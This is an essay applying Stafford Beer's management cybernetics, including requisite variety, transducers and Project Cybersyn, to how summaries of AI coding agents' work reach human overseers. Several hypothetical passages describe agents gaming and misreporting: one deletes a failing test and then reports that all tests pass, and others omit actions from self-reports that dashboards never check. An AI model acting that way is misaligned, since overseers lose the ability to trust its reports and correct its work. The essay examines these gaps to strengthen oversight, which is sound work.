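# What is lost when AI activity is summarised for human overseers: Stafford Beer's transducer principle applied to AI oversight

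## What stands between an AI system's activity and the people who oversee it?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person or organisation judges what the system does and has the power to correct or stop it. The overseer may be the programmer who set a task, the manager responsible for a department, or a public regulator. Few overseers watch the activity itself. An AI agent (a language model that can act through software over many steps) may spend an hour unwatched, reading files, running commands and rewriting a program. Afterwards its overseers get a message written by the agent, a chart, a request for approval, an audit finding or an official form.

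Each of these restates the activity in another form and leaves things out. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant, worked on the same problem in steelworks and governments. His field, management cybernetics, applies cybernetics to organisations. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) adopts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's definition of cybernetics as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Beer held that information changes form whenever it crosses from one part of an organisation to another, and that whatever translates it must be able to express every distinction it receives. Applying this to AI oversight requires a few terms, most of which Beer borrowed from Ashby and from electrical engineering.

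### Variety and Ashby's law

Variety is the number of states of a system that someone can tell apart. A light switch has two, and three switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Because these counts multiply, they grow quickly, so it is often easier to give variety in bits, as a base-2 logarithm. One switch then has 1 bit and three switches have 3 bits. A thousand switches have 1,000 bits, while the plain count has 302 digits.

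W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist who introduced the measure, argued that variety depends on the observer as well as on the thing observed. He described a semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions. Close up, an observer can distinguish 64 combinations. From far away, the observer cannot tell which arm is which, so "arm A up, arm B down" looks the same as the reverse, and only 36 combinations can be distinguished.

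A message carries information only if a different message could have come in its place. Ashby gave the example of two soldiers held prisoner by two enemy countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoner say that he is well, slightly ill or seriously ill. The other allows only "I am well" or no message at all, so that prisoner's wife learns that he is alive but nothing about his health. Similarly, if an agent ends nearly every job with "task complete", however the job went, an overseer learns very little from reading it.

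Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes only as far as the variety of its own responses allows. A regulator, in his sense, is anything meant to keep outcomes acceptable despite disturbances, such as a thermostat, a driver or a manager. Suppose there are twelve possible disturbances, and each leads to a different outcome if the regulator always responds the same way. With two responses, the regulator can at best reduce the twelve outcomes to six, and with three, to four. It needs twelve responses to hold the outcome constant.

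The assumption about separate outcomes matters because surroundings that absorb some of the disturbance leave the regulator less to do. Enough variety also doesn't guarantee success, since a regulator can still choose the wrong response. But the limit follows from counting, not experiment, so no new device can get round it. Ashby admitted that simple cases are obvious. A press photographer who has to deal with twenty subjects at different distances and in different light needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He thought the law was useful for systems too large for intuition, and his example was a dictator. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany, but Ashby reckoned that his control amounted to one man-power, a claim he left for the future to test.

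### How information reaches a manager

In *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, a taped seminar session kept by Liverpool John Moores University, Beer drew an organisation as a square for the management, a circle for the process it manages, and a wobbly outline for the environment around both. The environment has far more variety than the process, and the process has far more than the management, which does not know, for instance, the eye colour of the person at machine number six. By Ashby's law, the managers should be overwhelmed. Beer saw two ways to avoid this, and said that in thirty years of asking, no audience had named a management technique that fell outside them.

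Attenuation is any reduction of variety between a source and a receiver, whether by filtering, grouping, averaging or ignoring. Beer's everyday example was market research, which firms use to reduce a vast variety of people to a few groups worth approaching, although most people think of it as a way to learn more about the public. Amplification is any increase in the variety of responses available to a regulator. Advertising lets a handful of managers influence a whole market. Delegation also amplifies, since a head teacher with sixty teachers can respond to far more kinds of trouble than a head teacher alone.

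Channels connect the shapes and carry information at a limited rate. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge uses a telegraph to order one of nine engine speeds, at most once every five seconds, so the channel can carry only a little over 3 bits in that time. Beer added that the receiving end sets the real limit. A page of *The Times* could hold an enormous amount of small print, but its capacity is nil in practice if readers see the grey block and turn the page.

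A boundary separates two units that use different codes or categories. For example, a patient describes an ache that comes on at night, while the hospital's billing office uses numbered diagnoses. A transducer re-expresses information as it crosses the boundary. In this case, the transducer is the doctor, who chooses the diagnosis number. Beer traced the word to the Latin for "lead across". Without a transducer, even a good channel can't convey the meaning. Beer illustrated this by asking his audience to imagine him as a Chinese speaker telling them the secrets of the universe in a language none of them understood.

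Beer's favourite example of a failure came from the steel business. A company wanted its salesmen to report not only orders but also estimates such as each client's reliability and future demand. It widened the channel by enlarging the sales force by a fifth to make time for the extra reporting. Beer, then a trainee, spent a week with the man widely regarded as its best salesman, and watched him fill in the forms on a beach with invented figures. The company transferred the figures to punched cards, which it then left on shelves. The salesmen had worked out that nobody knew what to do with the figures. Beer blamed the transducer, though the incentives could equally be to blame, and the story is an anecdote he told years later to support his own point. It does illustrate his distinction between data and information. He used "information" only for what changes the person who receives it, so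 the figures on the shelves were only data.

Beer's best-known work, the Viable System Model, describes what any organisation needs to survive on its own. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traces the model to 1947, when he was an army psychologist in charge of 180 illiterate soldiers, and says it took him thirty years to develop. System One consists of the operating units, which do the work the organisation exists to do. Above them sit four management functions: System Two keeps the units from getting in each other's way, System Three runs the present business and allocates resources, System Four looks outward and ahead, and System Five sets policy and identity. The same structure repeats at every level, which Beer called recursion. A country's defence has an army, a navy and an air force as its operating units, the army has infantry, tanks and artillery and its own management, and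 so on down to individual soldiers. Information from the bottom therefore crosses a boundary at every level on its way up.

### The agent fleet: an invented example

An invented firm can illustrate such a chain with AI agents at the bottom. The firm runs 1,000 sessions a day with coding agents. In each session, the agent takes 59 actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. The surrounding software, not the agent, records every action and its result in an action log. At the end, the agent writes a self-report, a short message to whoever set the task, which makes four claims such as "fixed the date bug" or "all tests pass". The figures of 59 actions and four claims are medians from real sessions, reported in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026).

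The invented firm's scale is also plausible. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of coding-agent sessions. By September 2026, the collection held 2 million tool calls (the individual actions an agent takes through software) from more than 700 code repositories. The invented firm would produce that many tool calls in 34 days.

Nobody at the firm reads all 1,000 daily self-reports in full. A dashboard program sorts their claims into categories and turns them into twelve daily figures, such as sessions finished, bugs fixed and sessions with a reported failure. Once a week, an analyst uses the figures to write a page of about twenty sentences for management. Once a quarter, a compliance officer uses the weekly pages to fill in a regulator's ten-question form. For a thirteen-week quarter in which the agents work every day, the counts are as follows.

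| What the firm holds | Transducer that produced it | Items in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | The software that records each action | 5,369,000 actions |
| Self-reports | The agent, writing its final message | 364,000 claims |
| Dashboard | The program that sorts and counts claims | 1,092 figures |
| Weekly pages | The analyst | 260 sentences |
| Regulatory filing | The compliance officer, using the regulator's form | 10 answers |

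Each answer on the form summarises more than half a million actions. Even the top row is a translation of sorts, since the log records the agent's actions and their results but not the computation inside the model that led to them. The largest reduction in a single step is from the self-reports to the dashboard, where about 333 claims go into each figure. Everything below the second row also depends on what the agents wrote about themselves. This firm's dashboard program never reads the logs, so the regulator has no way to learn of an action that no self-report mentions.

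Counting items gives only a rough measure of variety, because one sentence can rule out many more possibilities than another. The loss is easier to measure when the summary is a single dashboard figure. If each session either reports a failure or does not, a day of 1,000 sessions can turn out in 2 to the power of 1,000 ways, a variety of 1,000 bits. The dashboard shows only the number of failures, which has 1,001 possible values, a variety of slightly under 10 bits. The missing 990 bits are the information about which sessions failed. The dashboard shows "30" both for one failure in each of thirty unrelated projects and for thirty failures in the code that handles customers' payments, although a manager would want to respond quite differently to the two.

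### Why something has to go

Letting the overseers see everything would move the boundary up a level without removing it. At ten seconds per action, one day's logs would take about 164 hours to read, or the full working day of 21 people. A firm could hire those readers, which in Beer's terms would amplify its management, but they would then have to report their findings to somebody who has perhaps an hour a day to listen. Replacing the readers with monitoring software would change the cost, but its findings would still have to reach a person in a form and quantity that the person can take in.

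Forwarding the full logs does not help either. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, a report that referred to every action would be as long as the log, and a manager who receives 59,000 entries each morning will skim them. Skimming is also a form of attenuation, but it follows no stated rule and leaves no record of what the reader skipped.

So some distinctions will disappear whatever the firm does, and the useful question is which ones. Beer gave the example of factory accountants who work out production costs as if all three shifts performed alike, though everyone there knows that they do not. This saves two-thirds of the record-keeping, but no later calculation can recover the differences between shifts from the combined total. Beer found this loss acceptable "so long as the choice is deliberate rather than accidental" and people remember that they made it.

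A natural test for deciding what to keep in a summary is whether a distinction is decision-relevant, meaning that the difference between two states should change what the overseer does. Beer told Ashby, who was a psychiatrist, that his profession had a vast number of names and qualifiers for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the finer naming did nothing to help manage the illness. Similarly, an overseer who can only accept or reject a session's work gains little for that decision from forty grades of quality.

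A detail that is irrelevant now can matter later. Beer's standard example of a detail that managers rightly ignore was eye colour, but he immediately added that eyes become important when somebody starts using welding equipment nearby. In the agent fleet, the order in which agents open files may interest nobody for a year, until customer data leaks and the order shows which agent read the password file first. The firm could recover that order if it had kept the logs, even if no manager had ever opened them, but not if it had kept only its dashboard.

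It also matters who decides what to leave out. In the fleet, the agent chooses which four things to mention about its 59 actions, so the system under oversight is the first to filter the account of its own work. The engineers who built the dashboard chose the twelve categories, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. The analyst chooses what gets a sentence. The regulator's staff wrote the ten questions, and they may never have seen an action log. The payment failures can disappear before they reach the form without anyone lying or deciding to remove them.

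## What does Beer's third principle demand of a transducer?

Beer's rule about translation is the third of four principles of organization in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), which rebuilt the Viable System Model from first principles. He reprinted all four in his 1989 paper on the model. The rule is hard to apply without the other three, because they specify how much a channel has to carry and for how long.

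### The four principles

Beer's first principle is that the varieties of management, operations and environment tend to become equal as they spread through an institution, even if nobody designs for it. A manager who can handle forty problems a week will handle about forty however many arise, and the rest go unattended. Beer wanted people to design for this balance "with minimum damage to people and to cost". *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?* (Schwaninger and Ott, 2023) quotes his name for the extreme case of attenuation, "sheer ignorance".

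Schwaninger and Ott also give an example of better design, which one of them got from Beer. A factory takes clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream. Instead of having inspectors try to keep up with everything the factory might release, the authorities could make it draw its water from below its own outlet, so that any poison would reach the factory first. Schwaninger and Ott admit that the case is idealised, but there is a close equivalent for AI agents. If a firm removes its agents' access to the payments code, its overseers no longer need reports on what the agents did to that code.

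*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes a different remedy from Beer's work, which is to give the parts of a system a good deal of autonomy because no central body can process enough variety to direct every action in detail. The paper applies this to AI agents. The centre then depends more heavily on what the agents report.

The second principle is about the four channels that link management, operation and environment, one in each direction between neighbours. Each must be able to transmit "information relevant to variety selection" faster than its source generates it. Selection here most plausibly means picking out one state from all the possible ones, such as which session failed. A channel only as fast as its source could never clear a backlog. A reviewer who can read 4,000 claims a day could just keep up with the invented firm's agents, but after one day off sick would stay 4,000 claims behind.

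Beer's third principle is that wherever information on a channel crosses a boundary, the transducer there must have at least as much variety as the channel. In his taped seminar, Beer counted eight such crossings in even the simplest organisation, because each of the four channels has a boundary at both ends.

In mathematical terms, a transducer is a rule that assigns an output message to every input message. It keeps every distinction only if it never assigns the same output to two different inputs, which is impossible when there are fewer outputs than inputs. Suppose the software around an agent distinguishes four outcomes of a session: finished and tested, finished but untested, partly finished, and failed. If the dashboard has only the labels "finished", "partly finished" and "failed", two outcomes must share a label. Most likely these are the two finished outcomes, and the manager can't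 tell tested work from untested.

A transducer can have enough labels and still lose distinctions. A dashboard with four labels loses one if its program files all finished work, tested or not, under "finished and tested". This limitation is serious for agents, whose self-reports are usually free text. English can express almost any difference between two sessions, so an agent that writes "all done" every time still satisfies Beer's rule if we only count the reports it could have written. Counting can show that a form has too few options, but judging free-text reports requires finding out which different logs led to the same report.

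The fourth principle requires the other three to hold continuously, "without hiatus or lags". The steel company's reporting system shows how a gap can do lasting harm. Beer says he eventually got the system to work, but nobody believed it. The salesmen had learned that nobody used their figures, so they went on sending rubbish. He compared this to the refractory period of a nerve cell, the pause after firing in which it cannot fire again, and thought the company would need years to recover.

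*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, reports a related argument that an audit at a single point in time cannot be the only oversight of a fleet whose agents choose their own paths. In the invented firm, a regulator who relied on the quarterly form would learn of a fault on the first day only after some 90,000 further sessions. Read literally, the fourth principle is impossible to meet, since every report takes time. A workable version would require news to arrive while the overseer can still act on it.

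### Blocks, channels and transducers

Beer thought his own contribution was to see that requisite variety applies in three separate places: the blocks (the management, the operation and the environment, as sources of variety), the channels between them, and the transducers at the boundaries. An organisation can be sound in two of these places and fail in the third. For example, a firm might have enough engineers to fix any fault and clear terms for describing faults, but allow only one page a week for reporting them.

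Ashby agreed about channels and readily treated transducers as a special aspect of transmission, but he doubted that the law could apply to blocks by themselves. Beer attributed this doubt to the law's origin, which he thought was probably the communication theory of the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon's tenth theorem sets a limit on how much error a second line, used for corrections, can remove from a noisy line. However, Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, says he found the law while working on regulation in biology and only afterwards noticed its relation to Shannon's theorem.

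The doubt has some force. Suppose a process has a hundred possible faults and its manager has a hundred possible remedies. The blocks match perfectly, but the remedies are useless if the manager receives no message identifying the fault.

Beer answered with the example of psychiatry, which has many diagnoses but few treatments. He could list only five treatments: psychoanalysis, convulsive therapy, tranquillisers, deep narcosis (prolonged sleep brought on by drugs) and surgery. Suppose there were 500 diagnoses and five treatments. Naming the diagnosis would take about 9 bits, but choosing the treatment would take only about 2.3. Every psychiatrist must in effect sort the 500 diagnoses into five groups, and the remaining detail does not affect the choice of treatment.

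The example shows that the variety of the blocks limits what can be achieved, however good the communication. It does not refute Ashby's point, because the manager with a hundred remedies could achieve a lot and still achieves nothing. An overseer of AI agents who has few responses would face the same limit, so a more detailed report would be useless. That overseer would gain more from being able to pause a single agent, withdraw its access to a database or undo one of its changes.

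Information that is useless for the decision at hand can still be useful for other purposes. Psychiatrists also use diagnoses to predict the course of an illness and to look for new treatments. If they had kept only five labels, they would have struggled to discover that a drug helped some patients under one label and harmed others. Likewise, a firm may learn which new control to build from incident records that change no decision today.

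Beer made an exception for short messages that give access to more detailed information, such as a map reference. On a British Ordnance Survey map, six digits identify one of a million squares within a larger lettered square, as long as the receiver has the map. The order to cut all stocks by 10 per cent does not qualify, because it is the same for every warehouse, whatever is in it. In the agent fleet, "session 412, action 37" works like a map reference. About 16 bits are enough to identify any one of the day's 59,000 actions, and anyone with the log can look up the rest. A dashboard figure of 30 failures does not identify the failures, so an overseer cannot use it to look them up, even if the firm has kept every log.

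### How managers can attenuate while transducers lose nothing

Beer's third principle requires the transducers between managers and the work to preserve every distinction the channel carries, which may be far fewer than the original activity contained. Managers can therefore still cut down the variety that reaches them, as Beer also requires. Somebody first decides what the channel should carry, and may discard nearly everything at that stage. Each translation after that should preserve whatever remains.

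Reducing 59 actions to one of four session outcomes is a drastic attenuation, but the firm may have chosen it for good reasons. The dashboard loses more information by merging tested with untested work, and perhaps nobody chose that loss, since the person who drew up the labels had only three colours available.

Beer used the algebraic idea of a homomorphism to describe reductions that keep the relationships a manager needs. A mapping *f* is a homomorphism if *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), so adding two things and translating the total gives the same answer as translating each and then adding. Counts of failures have this property. If Monday has 30 failures and Tuesday has 20, the two-day total is 50 whether the analyst counts failures across all the sessions or adds the daily figures.

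Percentages from different projects cannot be combined correctly without the number of sessions behind each one. Suppose one project has 10 failures in 100 sessions, or 10%, and another has 1 failure in 2 sessions, or 50%. The average of the two percentages is 30%, but the true failure rate across both projects is 11 in 102, or about 11%. An analyst who receives only the percentages cannot calculate the true rate or recover the totals. A firm that chose percentages because they are easy to read probably did not intend this.

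This solution conflicts with Beer's wording of the third principle, which refers to everything the channel is *capable* of distinguishing. A channel that can carry any English text has an enormous capacity, so any form at the end of it would break the rule, however sensible its questions. To avoid this, the reader has to assume that the third principle, like the second, covers only information "relevant to variety selection". Beer's 1989 restatement does not say this explicitly. The table shows how much the invented firm's daily channel would have to carry under different views of what is relevant.

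| What the firm treats as relevant | Capacity needed each day |
|---|---|
| Whether failures passed a set limit | 1 bit |
| How many sessions failed | Just under 10 bits |
| Which sessions failed | Up to 1,000 bits |
| The type of every action, if there are 16 types | Up to 236,000 bits |

Beer's four principles do not specify which row the firm should choose. A firm that declared only the top row relevant could satisfy the rules on channels and transducers with a single light that turns red or stays green. The choice is also somewhat circular, because relevance depends on the responses available to the overseers, who often learn which responses they need only after seeing what the agents do.

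Self-reports make the problem worse, because the agent selects and translates in one step. If a report omits a deleted file, a reader cannot tell whether the firm had decided deleted files don't matter or the agent left it out for its own reasons. A firm could separate selection from translation by listing in advance what every report must cover, such as tests run, files deleted and instructions not followed. The firm would then be choosing the attenuation itself, and it could check the agent's wording against the log.

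### Translation or reception?

So far, transduction has meant translation from one code into another. *What is an interface?* (2017), a blog post about organisational risk in hospitals, presents it as a change from one set of signals to another at a boundary, with different descriptions on either side. For example, a patient describes the hospital differently from how the hospital describes the patient.

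The economics writer Dan Davies reads the term more narrowly. He says that Beer took it from the cell biology of the eye, and that a receiver takes in only the part of a signal for which it already has a suitable structure. An animal without colour vision can look straight at a red berry among green leaves and miss the difference, even though nothing has been mistranslated.

Suppose a compliance officer opens a log in which an agent fails to make a test pass, deletes the test, and then reports that all tests pass. If transduction is translation, the danger is that the officer can't read the commands. The firm can address this by having a program translate each command into plain English, and it can check the translations against the original commands line by line.

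If transduction is reception, it fails when the officer reads "the agent deleted a test", understands the words and moves on. The officer has learned to look for personal data and breaches of software licences, and has no reason to find a deleted test alarming. A programmer would have stopped at that line. Better wording won't help much. The firm would have to train the officer or bring in the programmer. It would then have to test people to see whether this had worked, for instance by planting such incidents in logs and seeing who reacts.

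Beer's teaching supports both readings. The Latin root and the Chinese speaker from his seminar suggest translation. But when an audience member offered "the receptor" as the missing idea, Beer accepted it at once and gave "transducer" as the technical name. His steel story also fits reception better. Even if the punched cards had held the salesmen's figures perfectly, nobody in the company would have known what to do with them.

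Beer also told a story about Julio Sanguinetti, the president of Uruguay, whom he advised after the end of military rule. Sanguinetti asked every day for unusual figures such as sales of bus tickets and milk. Within about three months, a jump in electricity use convinced him that people were going back to work. The newspapers reported the recovery about nine months later, once standard indicators such as the trade gap had improved. Asked why the rest of the country hadn't heard earlier, Beer replied that the president had told people, but the press, which should have been the transducer, was busy with its own concerns. By Beer's own account, however, Sanguinetti had said that nobody else knew, so he may not have told them clearly.

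The receptor reading is the more demanding of the two, and probably the more useful for oversight, because it also tests the reader. But it risks making the third principle repeat the first. If having a receptor simply means having a different response for each message, then a shortage of receptors is a shortage of management variety, as in the psychiatric example. The two principles remain separate if receiving a message means noticing it. The compliance officer might have full authority to stop the agent, and so have the right response available, but never use it because the deleted test did not stand out.

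Both readings work only if someone can say where the boundary lies. *What is an interface?* questions this, because modern organisations keep redrawing their internal boundaries. *Walking the Line*, a paper on the Viable System Model, adds that most of the single lines in Beer's diagrams stand for several. Programming knowledge, legal categories and several weeks all separate the compliance officer from the agent. A plain-English version of the log addresses only the gap in programming knowledge.

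### Is the principle a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argues that Ashby's concept is "a limited tautology" and not a general law. According to Dewhurst, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design a controller. If Dewhurst is right, the criticism also affects Beer's third principle, which counts variety in the same way for transducers.

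Beer answered the charge of tautology by saying that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong. This works as a defence of the counting. Ten letters cannot fit into nine pigeonholes unless at least two share one, and that fact is no less valuable because it needs no experiment.

But the reply covers only the counting. Whether a real organisation meets its assumptions is an empirical question. Beer wrote that the Finance Act lacks the variety to regulate tax evasion and that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime. He gave no count for either side in that passage, so his evidence seems to be that evasion and crime continue. They might also continue if the authorities had enough responses but chose badly among them or could not afford to use them, so attributing every failure to a lack of variety doesn't help anyone diagnose a particular one.

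The third principle is easier to test, because we can often count a transducer's possible outputs before anything has gone wrong. If the regulator's ten questions all have yes-or-no answers, anyone can work out from the blank form that there are 1,024 ways to complete it. The completed form therefore cannot distinguish between more than 1,024 kinds of quarter, however much the compliance officer knows.

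Dewhurst's warning about missed options is also fair. A well-insulated house needs fewer heater settings than a draughty one, but a designer who thought only about matching variety with variety might buy a better heater and overlook the insulation. Ashby allowed for surroundings that absorb disturbances, and Beer's river example uses the same idea. Still, someone who has just read the third principle is likely to look for a better report, when restricting what the agents can do might be easier.

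When others called the law a truism, Beer asked why managers constantly act as if it were false. This is a reasonable answer, and the steel company is an example, since it spent a fifth more on salesmen without asking who would read their forms. The claim that varieties tend to equate has weaker support. *Designing viable social systems*, a paper on communication in the Viable System Model, reports that many studies and applications confirm it. But if managers ignore whatever they cannot handle, the problems they deal with will always match their capacity, whether or not the organisation is well run.

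### Can anyone count variety in a real organisation?

The essay *Ashby’s law of requisite variety* objects that the number of possible states of a large business cannot be calculated, because the business may track thousands of types of variable. It adds that counting states is only one of scores of ways to measure complexity, but accepts that people can still judge roughly which of two systems has more possible states.

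Beer relied on such comparisons. In the seminar, he asked his audience whether the management or the process had the greater variety, and they answered correctly without measuring anything. In one of his regulatory aphorisms, which he reprinted with the four principles, he wrote that nobody needs to enter a black box to calculate the variety it might generate. For example, a sealed box with three on-off lamps can show eight patterns, whatever is inside.

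Attempts to measure variety more fully have had mixed results. Lowe and Tinker (1976), in *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, proposed a set of observable quantities and measuring instruments for management control. Schwaninger and Ott count the possible designs of a catering business. Five features with four options each give 4⁵ = 1,024 designs, and eleven features give over four million. Fixing four of the eleven reduces the number to 16,384. However, the same paper gives the variety of an online market as 500,000 transactions, which cannot be compared with the catering figures because it counts events rather than possible states. Schwaninger and Ott concede that their numbers are "very abstract".

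As with Ashby's semaphore, the number of states also depends on the observer. In Schwaninger and Ott's example, a light bulb has two states for someone reading a book but three for an electrician, who distinguishes a bulb that is switched off from one that is broken. This matters less for a transducer, because once the firm has named the reader and the decision, it has fixed which states to count.

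Another difficulty is that states are rarely equally likely. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001) notes that variety can be expressed as entropy, which gives the average information in bits when some states are more common than others. If 3% of the invented firm's sessions fail, independently of one another, the daily pattern of failures carries about 194 bits instead of 1,000. But this calculation requires known frequencies, and overseers often care most about events too rare for their frequency to be known. If one session in a million leaked customer data, the firm would wait nearly three years on average for its first example.

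Beer's rough comparisons are enough to show that a manager cannot follow a thousand agents, and exact counts are possible for forms and labels. But a firm cannot use either method to determine which of two well-written, page-long summaries preserves more of what it needs.

Beer also argued that a system in balance doesn't need measuring. He took from Ashby the idea of a self-vetoing homeostat, in which each part signals to the others only that it is all right, until something becomes unstable. This is risky advice for anyone overseeing AI agents, because a dashboard with no category for deleted tests will stay green however many tests the agents delete.

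## How did Beer filter information for managers in Chile?

Project Cybersyn was a daily reporting system for Chile's nationalised factories. Beer designed it with a Chilean team between 1971 and 1973, which gave him a rare chance to specify the transducers himself. Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over much of the country's industry at the time, and the project ended with the military coup of 11 September 1973, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*.

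Beer mainly wanted to reduce the delay in economic data. In *Brain of the Firm*, he estimated that even the most advanced countries received theirs about nine months late, and then paid for forecasts to work out what was happening in the present. He proposed to collect figures from every plant daily. Chile had no foreign currency for new computers, so the team had to use two computers in Santiago and a network of telex machines, which exchanged typed messages.

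### From the kiln to the telex

Suppose the system includes a cement works whose kiln produces 60 tonnes a day. Before the works sends any figures, a team of operational researchers (specialists in the mathematical analysis of operations) visits it and draws a flow chart. Each process is a box, sized by how much material it handles, and thicker lines mean larger flows. The industrial designer Gui Bonsiepe set common rules for these charts, down to the curve of the corners, so that someone who had learned to read one could read them all.

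The teams used the charts to decide what to measure. They looked for stocks of raw material, stocks of finished goods and any process that might become a bottleneck, which in a cement works could well be the kiln. Beer also wanted to measure social unease, and the best way he could think of was to compare the number of employees on the payroll with the number who turned up. Ten or a dozen indicators were enough for each plant.

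The team then agreed two reference values for each indicator with the plant's management, by then usually a workers' committee, and stored them in the computer. After that, the plant had to send only one number per indicator each day. The team planned to process these numbers at once. Raúl Espejo, the project's senior manager in Chile, writes in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days in practice, which the team called "almost real time". This was still a great improvement on the earlier delay of nine months.

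### Turning tonnes into ratios

The two reference values came from a scheme in which Beer distinguished three levels of achievement. Actuality is what the plant does now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if people really worked at it. Potentiality is what it ought to be doing if it developed its resources and removed constraints, within what is already known to be feasible. Three ratios follow from them:

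- productivity = actuality ÷ capability
- latency = capability ÷ potentiality
- performance = actuality ÷ potentiality, which equals productivity × latency

When a smaller number is better, as with the number of workers needed for a job, the fractions are flipped so that 1 is always the best score.

Suppose a kiln produces 60 tonnes, could produce 80, and could reach 100 with a better fuel supply. Its manager then dismisses the maintenance crew. Output stays at 60 for now, but the most the kiln could produce falls from 80 to 64.

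| | Before the dismissals | After the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Actuality | 60 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Capability | 80 tonnes | 64 tonnes |
| Potentiality | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Productivity | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Latency | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Performance | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Productivity has risen, the wage bill has fallen, and this year's accounts will look excellent. Only the latency ratio shows that the manager has used up something the plant will need later. Beer had this kind of cost-cutter in mind, and thought that no ordinary financial report would show what he had done.

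However, the ratios will show the damage only after somebody revises the capability figure. The plant telexes only its actual output each day, so until then the computer will keep dividing by the old capability of 80 and all three ratios will stay the same.

Ratios also have no units, so one program could handle cement, cloth and refrigerators. A plant could add its own indicator without telling anyone what it measured. But ratios hide scale, so 0.75 might mean 60 tonnes out of 80 or 6,000 out of 8,000. The program took only two-digit ratios, which allow about a hundred values, or a little under 7 bits each. A plant with twelve indicators could send at most about 80 bits a day. Beer intended this drastic reduction because it justified spending heavily on a single, sophisticated filter.

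Beer also conceded that people would argue about capability and potentiality, and that the values they agreed on would be somewhat arbitrary. The absolute ratios were therefore only approximate, and the useful information was in how they changed over time.

### Separating chance from change

A kiln's output varies from day to day even when nothing is wrong. Suppose productivity at the cement works averages 0.75, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.03. A single day at 0.71 is unremarkable, but if nine days in a row average 0.71, something has probably changed. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of a nine-day average is 0.01, so chance alone would produce an average this low in about one nine-day period in 30,000.

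Factories had used this kind of reasoning for quality control for decades, and Beer had extended it to management at the Samuel Fox steelworks in Sheffield. There, according to *The Cybernetic Brain*, his productivity indices were meant to forecast how long any operation would take. His staff in Sheffield did the work with desk calculators and paper charts, while in Chile it was done by a suite of programs called Cyberstride.

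When a figure arrived, the program first tested whether it plausibly belonged with about sixty earlier values of the same indicator. This could catch a telex operator who typed 600 instead of 60. The program then looked up the capability and potentiality and calculated the three ratios. Because a ratio can't exceed 1, values near the top bunch together and don't follow the usual bell curve. The program applied a mathematical transformation to correct for this.

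The last step was the filter itself, which used a Bayesian method to revise probabilities as evidence arrived. It weighed whether the latest figures reflected ordinary chance, a one-off error, a jump to a new level, or the start of a trend. One bad day at the kiln could be a one-off error or a lasting drop, and the next few days' figures would make one much more likely than the other. The filter also became more sensitive whenever a change seemed possible. The method was so new that Beer learned of it from a phone call one night about a journal article. He read the article that night, and the next day he and his consultants scrapped the mathematics they had already agreed on.

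If chance could explain the figure, the program suppressed it. Otherwise it alerted the plant's managers. If they didn't clear the alert within an agreed time, it became an "algedonic" signal, an alarm sent to the level above them. Beer meant to discard all the data after filtering to avoid creating a vast bureaucracy, but the team arranged to store them for a while for comparison with the government's budget plan.

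This is a clear example of deliberate attenuation. The designers wrote down what counted as a real change, and the program applied the same rule every day.

### What managers could see

Each level above the plant (enterprise, sector, branch and industry as a whole) was supposed to have its own flow chart and indicators. Beer thought it absurd to send a minister the daily output of a limestone crusher. But all production happens in plants, so every higher figure had to be combined from plant figures. The ratios can't simply be averaged, just as the percentages of failed sessions can't. Beer admitted that the team solved this problem in a "rough-and-ready" way and that much remained to be done.

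The figures were meant for an operations room in Santiago, a hexagon ten metres across. One screen showed alerts for the level under discussion and another showed alarms from the levels below. Three more displayed flow charts, which people chose from a stock of 1,200 slides by pressing five large knobs in the arm of a chair. The menu held thirty titles, the most the ergonomists thought a screen could usefully hold, and the five knobs gave 32 combinations, enough to select any of them. Beer wanted knobs that people could thump because he intended the room for workers' committees, not an elite.

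There was no money to connect the operations room's alert screens to the computer, so someone had to update them by hand. That person, moving symbols on a board, was the system's last transducer. The room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973, but Beer made clear that it was not running the Chilean economy and that the linkages were still missing.

### What had no indicator

The filter could only work on the measures selected using the flow charts. If nobody at the cement works had chosen to measure dust in the air, the workers' lungs could get worse without changing any ratio. The attendance figure was ambiguous, because a flu epidemic and a dispute with management would lower it in the same way.

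Beer anticipated this problem. Routine reporting compares events with a model of standard behaviour, so it can't represent anything new, which he called a problem of requisite variety. He proposed giving senior management direct access to operations through a kind of internal audit that did not depend on the pre-arranged measures. Cybersyn's telex network may have met part of this need, because people could use it to consult one another as well as to send figures.

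A stoppage in October 1972 exposed a larger gap in Cybersyn. It disrupted the distribution of goods, and neighbourhood councils and volunteers began organising supplies themselves. Cybersyn's model of the economy consisted of things somebody owned, chiefly factories, and treated distribution only as a link between them and the public. Beer concluded that he had left out a whole level of organisation. He pointed out that his ratios could easily have covered it. For meat, actuality would be the amount a neighbourhood had, capability the amount it could have under rationing, and potentiality the amount it wanted. The designers missed this level because they had been thinking about ownership and had not looked for indicators anywhere else.

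After the stoppage, ministries and the central bank joined the telex network, but the filter still covered only industry. Beer inferred that fast communication helps a great deal even when the filtering is fairly crude. This counts against the view that the filter was the most important part of the system.

### Who chose the indicators, and how much ran?

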